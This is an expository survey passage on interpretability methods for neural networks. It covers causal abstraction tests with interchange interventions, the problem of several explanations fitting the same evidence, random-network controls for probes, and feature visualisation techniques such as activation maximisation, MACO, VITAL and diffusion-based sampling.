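Researchers disagree about whether explanations should give a network's individual neurons special status. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* distinguishes three hypotheses about how networks encode information. The first is that individual neurons, or separate groups of them, carry the information. The second, the linear representation hypothesis, allows linear mixtures of neurons such as s, and most current methods assume it. The third and most permissive allows any function of the activations, however complicated.

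### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

One way to choose variables is to start with a guess about the network's algorithm. *Faithful, Interpretable Model Explanations via Causal Abstraction* (2022), an article from the Stanford AI Lab, describes how to test such a guess. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the model's variables have the same effects as matching interventions inside the network.

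The article's example is a network that adds three numbers. The guess is that it first adds the first two numbers to get S1 and then adds the third. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another:

1. For the input (1, 3, 5), the algorithm computes S1 = 4 and outputs 9.
2. For (4, 5, 6), it computes S1 = 9 and outputs 15.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace S1 with 9. The algorithm now outputs 9 + 5 = 14.
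4. Do the same in the network. Copy the activation of the hidden neuron suspected of holding S1 from the second run into the first, and see whether the output is 14.

An output of 14 is evidence that the neuron plays the role of S1. If the neuron held only the first number, the swap would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and if it held the full total, the swap would give 15. Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly if it computes the answers another way.

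As in resample ablation, the copied values are ones the network produces. The main difficulty is finding where a variable is represented, because a variable such as S1 may be spread over several neurons and the number of possible locations is enormous. Later work therefore trains a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new variables, chosen so that swapping them has the predicted effects. The mapping must be reversible so that the altered values can be converted back into activations.

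### When the mapping does the work

A trained mapping can be too good. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if mappings may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem has five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as digital pictures are;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
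- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer retains everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible mapping can compute from it whatever the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the mapping can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The network then matches the algorithm perfectly, even though it may never have followed the algorithm's steps.

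The experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not solve the task. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With the most flexible mapping, a small network with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of over 80%. Another task was to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Flexible mappings perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task.

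The choice of mapping also affected which layers seemed to contain the algorithm. In a network trained on the first task, linear mappings found the intermediate steps in the early layers but much less clearly in the third, while flexible mappings found them almost perfectly in every layer. A claim that a network computes something "in layer one" can therefore depend on the type of mapping used.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. In one experiment, a mapping trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another. One algorithm for the equality task never rose much above 50% accuracy with any mapping, which the researchers attribute to a mapping network that was too small. High interchange accuracy on examples like those used in training is weak evidence when the mapping is very flexible.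 It is stronger evidence when the mapping is simple, or when the mapping also works on names that were not in the training sentences.

### When the evidence fits several explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every competing one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise with three ingredients: a distribution μ over the questions an explanation has to answer, a set E of candidate explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The average error of a candidate e is

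L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)]

where q is a question drawn from μ. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest average error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Whether this holds depends on the questions and the candidates as well as on the network.

The paper's worked example has the same structure as the two-feature classifier on its training data. The candidate explanations are circuits, parts of the network that might account for its behaviour on their own, with all other hidden units set to zero.

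| Candidate | Neither feature | Both features | Neither, do(h1 = 1) | Neither, do(h2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No hidden units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two columns of scores cover the only cases in the training data, and three candidates fit them perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not settle the choice, since h1 alone and h2 alone are equally small and the two units play identical roles in the network. The interventions in the last two columns rule out every candidate except the circuit with both units.

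Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They count two explanations of the same behaviour in the same style as incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

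They first searched for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, giving more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

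The 85 circuits are less worrying because they only had to give the right answers on their own, as h1 does on the training data. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that uses interventions. Still, XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a small amount of added noise, so few different swaps could rule out a wrong match.

When Méloux and colleagues enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one match, and none had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates brought no clear further reduction. This is mildly encouraging for large networks, which have to use the same neurons for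 many tasks.

A large network has too many candidate circuits to list, so Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 if the earlier layers have at least one. Larger inputs therefore do not remove the problem, although the layers they searched were still tiny.

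### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, recommends repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the network as a safeguard. Its simplest example shows why this is needed. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT, a language model, with random weights. Some summaries of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) predicted this better than chance.

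Correcting for the number of correlations tested would be expected to remove the first finding. The success of the probe is harder to deal with. A random network scrambles its input but does not erase it, so a probe can still use the words of the review. The researchers therefore turn the safeguard into a statistical test. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

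Twenty copies are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

The researchers compared trained BERT with 100 random copies. For film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in each word's representation before the first layer and survives even random processing.

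A third experiment used probes to predict latitude and longitude from place names. The input representations alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be chance. Here the control supported the claim that the network had learned something about geography, but much less than the raw score suggested.

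These tests show what a probe can read from activations but don't show whether the network uses it. The paper calls the random control a low bar. The control can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, but it cannot distinguish between the competing explanations of a trained XOR network.

### Assumptions that papers leave out

If several explanations fit, a causal claim depends on the assumptions that rule out the others. In May 2026, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* checked whether papers state these assumptions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. Joshi and colleagues had earlier looked at whether the field's claims are worded too strongly, rather than at the assumptions needed for them to follow.

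One of their examples is a well-known circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 small by copying activations between runs. A year later, other researchers showed that this kind of experiment can mislead when it copies only part of a layer's activity. The copied part may activate a pathway that the network does not normally use, so the output changes as predicted but for the wrong reason. The original paper assumed that no such pathway was involved, but did not say so.

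Lin and Liu first examined ten papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three included a partial check. Five used a score, such as a circuit's accuracy, in place of an argument that the circuit was the cause.

They then had two people code 30 papers. The coders again found no section dedicated to assumptions, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of an argument, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. These figures are uncertain because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract cannot contain a section on assumptions, so finding none is very weak evidence that the full papers lack one. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26,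 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The ten papers are better evidence because the coding drew on their main text, but only one person coded them and the sample was not random. The audit supports the conclusion that some influential papers have omitted these assumptions, but it cannot establish how common the omission is.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would change if that assumption failed. For example, someone who calls h1 "the zebra unit" would have to state that they assume no other unit can produce the score.

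### Narrowing the candidates

The obvious response to the theorem about flexible mappings is to restrict the mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, linear mappings followed the training of the largest Pythia model fairly closely and came near a perfect match only when it was fully trained, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. This makes linear mappings look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they cannot justify that formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task. They may also miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly. The restriction is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the network stores the concept linearly.

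Asking more questions about the network is a better response to redundancy than removing some, because only new questions can rule out a candidate that already fits perfectly. The last two columns of the circuit table show an example. Those questions were easy to choose because the classifier has two hidden units and a known formula. In a large network, backups may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

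A simpler weakness of many experiments is that they report an accuracy from a limited number of swaps without saying how uncertain it is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, from July 2026, treats the accuracy as an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions and puts error bounds on it. If the experimenter fixes the number of tests n in advance, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most ε when

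n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.05, the formula gives 738 tests. Researchers often check the results as they go and stop when the results look good, which invalidates the formula. The paper therefore also provides bounds that remain valid however often they check.

One experiment reduced a 512-neuron layer of a handwriting classifier to 256 neurons and tested whether the smaller network behaved like the original when activations were swapped. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduction agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. With a 50% chance, the same reduction agreed only 69% of the time, and no reduction could be certified at 90%. Calling a reduction faithful to the network therefore means little unless the experimenter specifies which interventions the claim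 covers.

The paper notes that such bounds show how well an explanation scores, but not whether other explanations also score well. In GPT-2 small, circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) all passed a certified threshold of 90% on a sentence-completion task, so the threshold alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation without having to choose one. Their test changes parts of each network that do not matter for the task and compares the resulting activations. On the same kind of sentence completion, similarity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one, though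 they would still have to find the right explanation of the small model.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers reply that having several good explanations is not a problem. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, which accepts an explanation if it lets people predict or control the network. They compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position, but recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. Multiple explanations are a bigger problem for someone who believes the network follows one true algorithm, because the evidence then has to identify that algorithm.

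The pragmatic reply works well for the two descriptions of the zebra classifier, one using h1 and h2 and the other using s and d. They agree about every possible intervention, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. The reply works less well for circuits that only fit the same data. The circuits "h1 alone" and "h2 alone" agree on every training picture, but for an animal with stripes and no mane, one predicts a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Anyone who relies on the wrong circuit will mispredict the score for such an animal.

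People therefore need the explanations that fit to agree only on the question at hand. An engineer deciding whether to delete a channel can use any of these explanations if they all predict the same result. If they predict different results, the engineer can delete the channel and run the network to see what happens. It is harder to settle what to name a channel this way, because its effect on the output does not show what it responds to. Two people may agree on every effect of the pedestrian detector's map 28 and still disagree about whether it represents feet.

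## How feature visualisation produces an image

One way to investigate whether map 28 responds to feet is to produce a feature visualisation of it and see whether feet appear. Researchers call the search for such a picture activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives the simplest form of the objective:

x* = arg max a(x)

Here x is a picture, a(x) is the unit's activation, and arg max picks out the picture with the highest activation. Researchers usually subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for pictures they consider unrealistic:

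x* = arg max (a(x) − λR(x))

The number λ sets how much activation they will give up for a more realistic picture.

### Following the slope

Unlike training, activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture:

1. Start from random pixels.
2. Run the picture through the network and calculate the objective.
3. Work backwards through the network to find the slope for each pixel value, meaning how much a small change in it would alter the objective.
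4. Move every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the objective stops rising, or for a fixed number of steps.

Without a penalty, each round replaces x with x + η · ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use 1,000 rounds in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*.

The two-feature classifier's score is min(1, x1 + x2). While x1 + x2 is less than 1, the score has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature, so the search increases both at the same rate. Once the sum reaches 1, the slopes are zero and the search stops.

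| Start (stripes, mane) | End | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.9, 0) | (0.95, 0.05) | 1 |

Both results get the full score, and neither occurs in the training data. (The second row treats the ReLU's slope at zero as 1. Most software uses 0 there and would stop at (1, 0).) Every input whose features sum to at least 1 is a maximum, so the starting point determines which one the search finds.

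A penalty can remove this dependence. With R(x) = x1² + x2² and λ = 0.1, both searches end at (0.5, 0.5). The answer is unique only because the penalty favours small numbers. The classifier scores half-strength stripes with half a mane no higher than any other maximum.

### Choosing what to maximise

The target can be a single neuron, a whole channel or a class score. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly uses channels. A channel's average activation rises with every position where its pattern occurs, so maximising it favours images that repeat the pattern. Zhu and Cangelosi found such tiling in the middle and deep layers of a small convolutional network and suggested that it might help the network recognise objects in different poses and sizes. However, the choice of target could explain the tiling even if tiling doesn't help recognition.

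Vision transformers split a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one position in that list as a channel and combine its values over all patches.

To visualise a class, researchers usually maximise its score rather than its softmax probability, because the probability also depends on the other classes' scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, tried both and got clearer pictures from the score.

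### Four methods that resemble it

Several other techniques also produce pictures from a network, but they answer different questions.

| Method | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | A unit | A new picture that activates the unit strongly |
| Saliency map | A photograph and a class | A map of the pixels where small changes would affect the class score most |
| Deconvolution | A photograph and a unit active on it | The pattern in that photograph that activated the unit |
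| Inversion | A photograph and a layer | A new picture with similar activations in that layer |
| Natural exemplars | A dataset and a unit | The real pictures that activate the unit most |

A saliency map shows the sizes of the slopes from step 3, calculated once for a real photograph. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute slope among each pixel's three colour values. The map depends on the photograph, whereas activation maximisation doesn't need one.

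Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show which input patterns excite a feature map. The method passes the map's activation back through the layers to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues proved that this is almost the same as computing the gradient. The two calculations differ only at the ReLUs, where the gradient calculation blocks the backward signal if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, while deconvolution blocks it if the backward signal itself is negative.

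Inversion, which Mahendran and Vedaldi developed, shows what information about a photograph a given layer retains. If two photographs differ only in a detail that the layer discards, their inversions should look alike. Inversion describes the whole layer but does not isolate what one unit responds to.

Natural exemplars are the closest alternative to synthesised images, and their weakness is the main argument for synthesis. If a unit responds to photographs of lawn mowers on grass, the photographs don't show whether it responds to the mower, the grass or both. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. This is sound for a search that starts from noise and changes pixels freely, because such a search adds grass only if grass raises the activation. The argument weakens as researchers restrict the search to realistic pictures,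 which they have to do to get anything recognisable.

### Why a free search produces noise

Without restrictions, the search usually produces an image that looks something like coloured static, and the unit responds to it very strongly. A linear example helps explain why. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour picture, and a typical weight has size 0.1. Changing every number by only 0.01, in whichever direction raises the score, adds about 3 to it. If the signs of the weights vary from pixel to pixel, the combined change looks like noise.

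Deep networks have a similar weakness, although they are not linear. Olah and colleagues suspect that pooling layers, and filters that move more than one pixel at a time, create rapidly varying patterns in the slopes. They say nobody fully understands the effect, but they connect it to adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

Newer networks seem worse affected. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 method to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, the resulting images had far more fine-grained variation than real photographs. The researchers did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

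The noise is a valid result of the search, since the unit really does respond to it. But most people want to know what the unit responds to in photographs, and they can learn very little about that from the noise.

### Remedies from 2009 to 2017

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation. They constrained the picture by rescaling it after every step so that the norm of its pixel values matched the average in the data. They used small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12 patches of natural images. For a given unit, most of their nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the input.

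One of Erhan and colleagues' networks could also generate pictures, so they fixed a unit at 1 and sampled what the network produced. The samples looked like training examples, while the optimised pictures looked more like parts of images. They thought the optimised pictures might represent the unit more accurately, since the samples also reflected the other units involved. Researchers still have to choose between complete, natural pictures and ones that isolate a unit.

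In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They penalised the squared norm, started from a blank picture and added the average training picture to the result. Later researchers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) or blurred the picture after every step. Both remove static, but they also weaken real edges, where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new penalties to get more recognisable pictures.

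Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced hand-written penalties with a learned image generator. The generator G turns a code c, a list of numbers, into a picture. Its developers had trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations in one layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The search changes only the code:

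c* = arg max (a(G(c)) − 0.005 ‖c‖)

The search can therefore find only pictures that the generator can produce. The results looked almost like photographs, though the researchers chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures. The researchers found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable it was.

In this paper, the synthetic picture for the "lawn mower" neuron contained grass, which made Nguyen and colleagues more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But the generator could have learned from ImageNet photographs to draw grass around a mower, whether or not the neuron responds to it. Removing the grass and measuring the activation again would show whether the neuron does.

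In 2017, Olah and colleagues obtained clear pictures without a learned generator by combining several simpler techniques. One technique moves, scales and rotates the picture slightly at random before each step, so the search favours patterns that survive these changes. Static usually does not, because it depends on the exact alignment of pixels.

They also changed how the search represents a picture. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each it contains. Olah and colleagues adjusted the waves instead of the pixels and gave more weight to the broad ones:

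x = F⁻¹(w · z)

Here z describes the waves, w contains their weights, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture. A step in z changes the picture as an ordinary step would, except that it multiplies each wave's part of the slope by the square of its weight. A broad wave with weight 10 therefore grows 100 times as fast as a fine wave with weight 1 and the same slope.

This adds no penalty, so Olah and colleagues wondered whether it only speeds up the search or also changes the result. In the two-feature classifier, it changes the result, because many inputs are equally good and the choice of units influences which one people see. Suppose the search represents stripes as x1 = 2z1 and keeps the mane in its original units. Stripes then grow four times as fast as the mane, and the search from (0.1, 0.1) ends at (0.74, 0.26) instead of (0.5, 0.5).

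The last technique was a diversity term, which rewards differences between several pictures generated at once. For one channel, a single picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included pictures without eyes, which suggested that the channel responds to fur texture instead, and dataset examples broadly supported this (one was a spoon with a similar texture and colour). In the two-feature classifier, the two full-score inputs furthest apart are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a diversity term could show that either feature is enough. However, rewarding difference can also introduce details unrelated to the unit.

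### MACO: fixing the amount of each wave

Fel and colleagues found that the 2017 techniques failed on newer networks however many random transformations they used. Their own method, MACO, goes further with the wave description. Each wave has a magnitude r (how strong it is) and a phase φ (where its peaks fall), so the full description of a picture is

z = r · e^(iφ)

MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases. Fine waves can't dominate the picture because the optimisation can't strengthen them. Fixing the magnitudes also halves the number of values to optimise and removes the need to choose λ. The method relies on evidence that people recognise objects mainly from phase.

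Fixing the magnitudes does not ensure that the picture looks natural, since random phases with the same magnitudes would show no objects. MACO therefore still adds noise at each step and enlarges a random crop covering about a quarter of the picture. It also averages the size of the slopes at each pixel over the whole search to produce a transparency map, which fades out areas that mattered little.

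Fel and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, using a vision transformer called FlexiViT. The naturalness measure below is the distance between the generated images and real photographs of the class, calculated from a network's activations. None of these versions uses the transparency map.

| Version | Distance from real photographs | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method with transformations | 673 | 3.2 |
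| 2017 Fourier method without transformations | 736 | 12.4 |
| MACO with noise and crops | 618 | 5.1 |
| MACO with noise only | 680 | 8.2 |
| MACO without transformations | 707 | 11.7 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between natural-looking pictures and high scores. The table shows that it comes mostly from the transformations. Adding noise and crops to MACO lowers the class score by 6.6 points and brings most of the gain in naturalness, whereas fixing the magnitudes without transformations lowers the score by only 0.7 points. With transformations, MACO does better than the older method on both measures, so a better method can improve naturalness without losing activation.

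Some units may respond to patterns that are rare in photographs, and MACO could hide those patterns. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from natural magnitudes to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on.

### VITAL: matching real activations

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for a new picture that produces a distribution of activations in several layers similar to that of real reference pictures. This largely replaces maximising an activation. For a class, the references are random training pictures with that label. For an internal unit, they are the patches of training pictures that activate it most, with at most one patch per picture.

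VITAL compares distributions by sorting. Suppose a channel has activations (5, 1, 3) at three positions in the new picture and (2, 4, 0) in a reference:

1. Sort the reference values to get 0, 2 and 4.
2. Give each position in the new picture the reference value of the same rank. The highest activation, 5, gets the target 4, the lowest gets 0 and the middle one gets 2, so the targets are (4, 0, 2).
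3. Average the squared differences, which here gives (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.

The search changes the picture to reduce this loss, summed over channels and layers, plus small penalties for total variation and the norm. If there are several references, VITAL averages their sorted values first. Sorting discards where a pattern appears but keeps how much of it there is, so a picture tiled with 50 dog faces would have far too many high activations to match photographs with one dog each.

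Matching everything in the references would also reproduce their backgrounds. If animals with visible ears usually stood on grass, the visualisation of an ear unit would include grass. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the target unit before matching. They calculate relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards from the target unit and divides its activation among earlier units. The visualisation therefore depends partly on how well this method separates ears from grass.

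VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a class picture, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and two to three minutes to make one for an internal unit. Its pictures are cleaner, and Görgün and colleagues report that people found them easier to understand. They also criticise learned generators because nobody can tell which parts of a picture come from the generator, but VITAL's references raise a similar problem. The references for a class are images that people have labelled as that class, so a zebra picture shows how the network represents typical zebras, not necessarily what would raise the zebra score most. With zebras from the training data as references, VITAL would optimise towards (1, 1) in the two-feature classifier and would not show that one feature is enough.

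### Sampling with a diffusion model

Every penalty implies some view of which pictures are likely. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, made this explicit by writing each step as a sum of three changes:

new x = x + ε₁ · ∂ log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂ log p(class | x)/∂x + noise

The first change makes the picture more typical of a distribution p, known as the image prior. The second makes the classifier more confident, and the noise adds variety. Plain activation maximisation makes only the second change. Adding a penalty on the picture's squared norm is equivalent to assuming that p is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on a blank picture.

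They saw it as a defect that different starting points lead to the same picture, although Erhan and colleagues had welcomed this as a sign that one picture could characterise a unit. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, optimised pictures resembled the nine training photographs with the highest activations and missed most of the variety in the class.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, develop this idea with a modern image prior. They look for a distribution of pictures, q, with an average activation of at least m and the smallest possible KL divergence from the distribution of natural images, p. If s(x) is the activation, the solution is

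q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra unit of activation multiplies a picture's relative probability by e^β, so at β = 0 activation has no effect and the samples are ordinary pictures. A higher target m requires a higher β.

They argue that one optimised picture represents such a distribution badly, because the most likely picture can be very untypical. For example, if 3,072 pixel values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the most likely picture is all zeros. By the bound they prove, the probability of drawing a picture with less than half the usual norm is below 10⁻¹⁸⁷. Natural images do not follow this distribution, but the example shows how misleading a maximum can be in many dimensions.

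Zhou and colleagues approximate p with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, adds the unit's influence at each step:

1. Predict the finished, noise-free picture from the current noisy one.
2. Take the diffusion model's usual step, which removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
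3. Calculate the activation on the predicted picture, find its slope with respect to the current noisy picture, and move slightly in the direction that raises it.

They prove that a sampler with the right correction at every noise level would draw exactly from q. That correction is unknown in practice, so step 3 approximates it. The proof therefore supports the general approach but does not guarantee that EnergyDPS draws samples in the right proportions.

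### Natural pictures or strong activation

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers visualised features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, which describes a layer's activations with many new variables, only a few of them active at once. For one such feature, they increased β and used KID to measure how far 2,000 generated pictures moved from the diffusion model's ordinary output. KID compares two collections of pictures and is close to zero when they come from the same distribution.

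| Pictures | Average activation | Distance from ordinary output |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Weak guidance | 6.2 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.3 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.2 | 64.7 |

Some increase is unavoidable, because pictures that show one feature strongly should differ from a random selection. The table therefore shows that more activation requires moving further from the prior, but it doesn't show that the strongly guided pictures look unnatural.

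The subject of the pictures can change as the activation rises. For another feature, pictures at moderate activation showed green surfaces with white lines, like a tennis court. At higher activation, a tennis ball appeared and the surroundings became more variable. Someone who saw only the picture at maximum activation would call this a tennis-ball feature and miss its response to courts. Even this single example is a good reason to generate pictures at several levels of activation.

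To compare methods fairly, Zhou and colleagues adjusted them to reach similar activations on 100 random features, with averages of 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58 and MACO 0.42. The higher score is weak evidence of a better explanation, because a model trained to produce photographs has an advantage on such a measure. Fel and colleagues had excluded learned priors from their comparison for a similar reason. EnergyDPS was also slower, taking 96 seconds per picture compared with 48 for MACO, though scanning ImageNet for natural exemplars took over an hour.

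### What comes from the unit and what from the prior

One way to separate the prior's contribution from the units' is to keep the prior fixed and change what the units have learned, as Nguyen and colleagues did in 2016. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The same generator then produced pictures with cut-up objects, wrong colours or blur for the altered classes, and often normal-looking pictures for the ordinary ones.

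The generator therefore did not impose normal structure, colours and sharpness on every unit. This is good evidence about overall appearance, but the test did not measure whether the generator adds objects that usually occur together, such as grass and mowers. The pictures also got worse when the network under study was less like the one used to train the generator, so the prior mattered.

In the opposite test, Zhou and colleagues kept the units and changed the prior. They replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, and the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They rightly conclude that a visualisation depends on its prior. But a quality score doesn't measure whether people would still recognise the same concept. Asking people to describe the pictures from each prior would be a better test, and researchers could then attribute any content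 that appeared with both priors to the unit with more confidence.

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the unit only partly determines the picture. While guiding samples towards a feature, they also rewarded a match with a written description of a great white shark. The match score rose from 4 to 41 across the samples and the content changed dramatically, yet the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Rewarding similarity to a chosen photograph had much the same effect. Zhou and colleagues use these results to argue against adding outside objectives. The results also show that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally, so in an ordinary visualisation the prior must determine whatever the feature does not.

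A perfect prior would not solve this problem. In the two-feature data, half the animals are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Sampling from p(x) · exp(βy) with β = 2 gives (1, 1) about 88% of the time and (0, 0) about 12%. Every sample is realistic, but a classifier that used only stripes (y = x1) would give the same distribution of samples. Plain activation maximisation from (0.1, 0.1) distinguishes the two classifiers, ending at (0.5, 0.5) for the original and (1, 0.1) for the stripes-only one. However, no animal in the data looks like either result.

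## What a unit's maximum can and cannot show

People usually conclude from a feature visualisation that the unit detects what the image shows, because that image activates the unit more than any other. If the visualisation of map 28 contained feet, many people would call map 28 a foot detector.

The conclusion that a unit "detects feet" depends on a premise people rarely state, that the unit's behaviour at its maximum is a good guide to its behaviour on ordinary pictures. The claim means that the unit generally responds strongly to street photographs when feet are visible and weakly when they are not. A visualisation shows its response to only one picture, which the search selected because the response was extreme.

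In 2009, Erhan and colleagues wrote cautiously that the pattern producing the highest response "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". By 2017, Olah and colleagues were recommending optimisation as a way to understand "what a model is really looking for".

### What someone can predict from a maximum

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned the premise into a mathematical question. They treat a unit as a function f that takes a picture, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They define its visualisation as four pieces of information:

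Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_max is a picture with the highest possible activation, x_min is a picture with the lowest, and f_max and f_min are those activations. This definition is generous, because real searches may miss the true maximum and researchers often publish no minimum.

"Understanding" a unit is a vague goal, so they replace it with a test. Someone who understands a unit from its visualisation should be able to predict its activation on a new picture. "Decoder" is their term for any rule that turns the four pieces of information into predictions.

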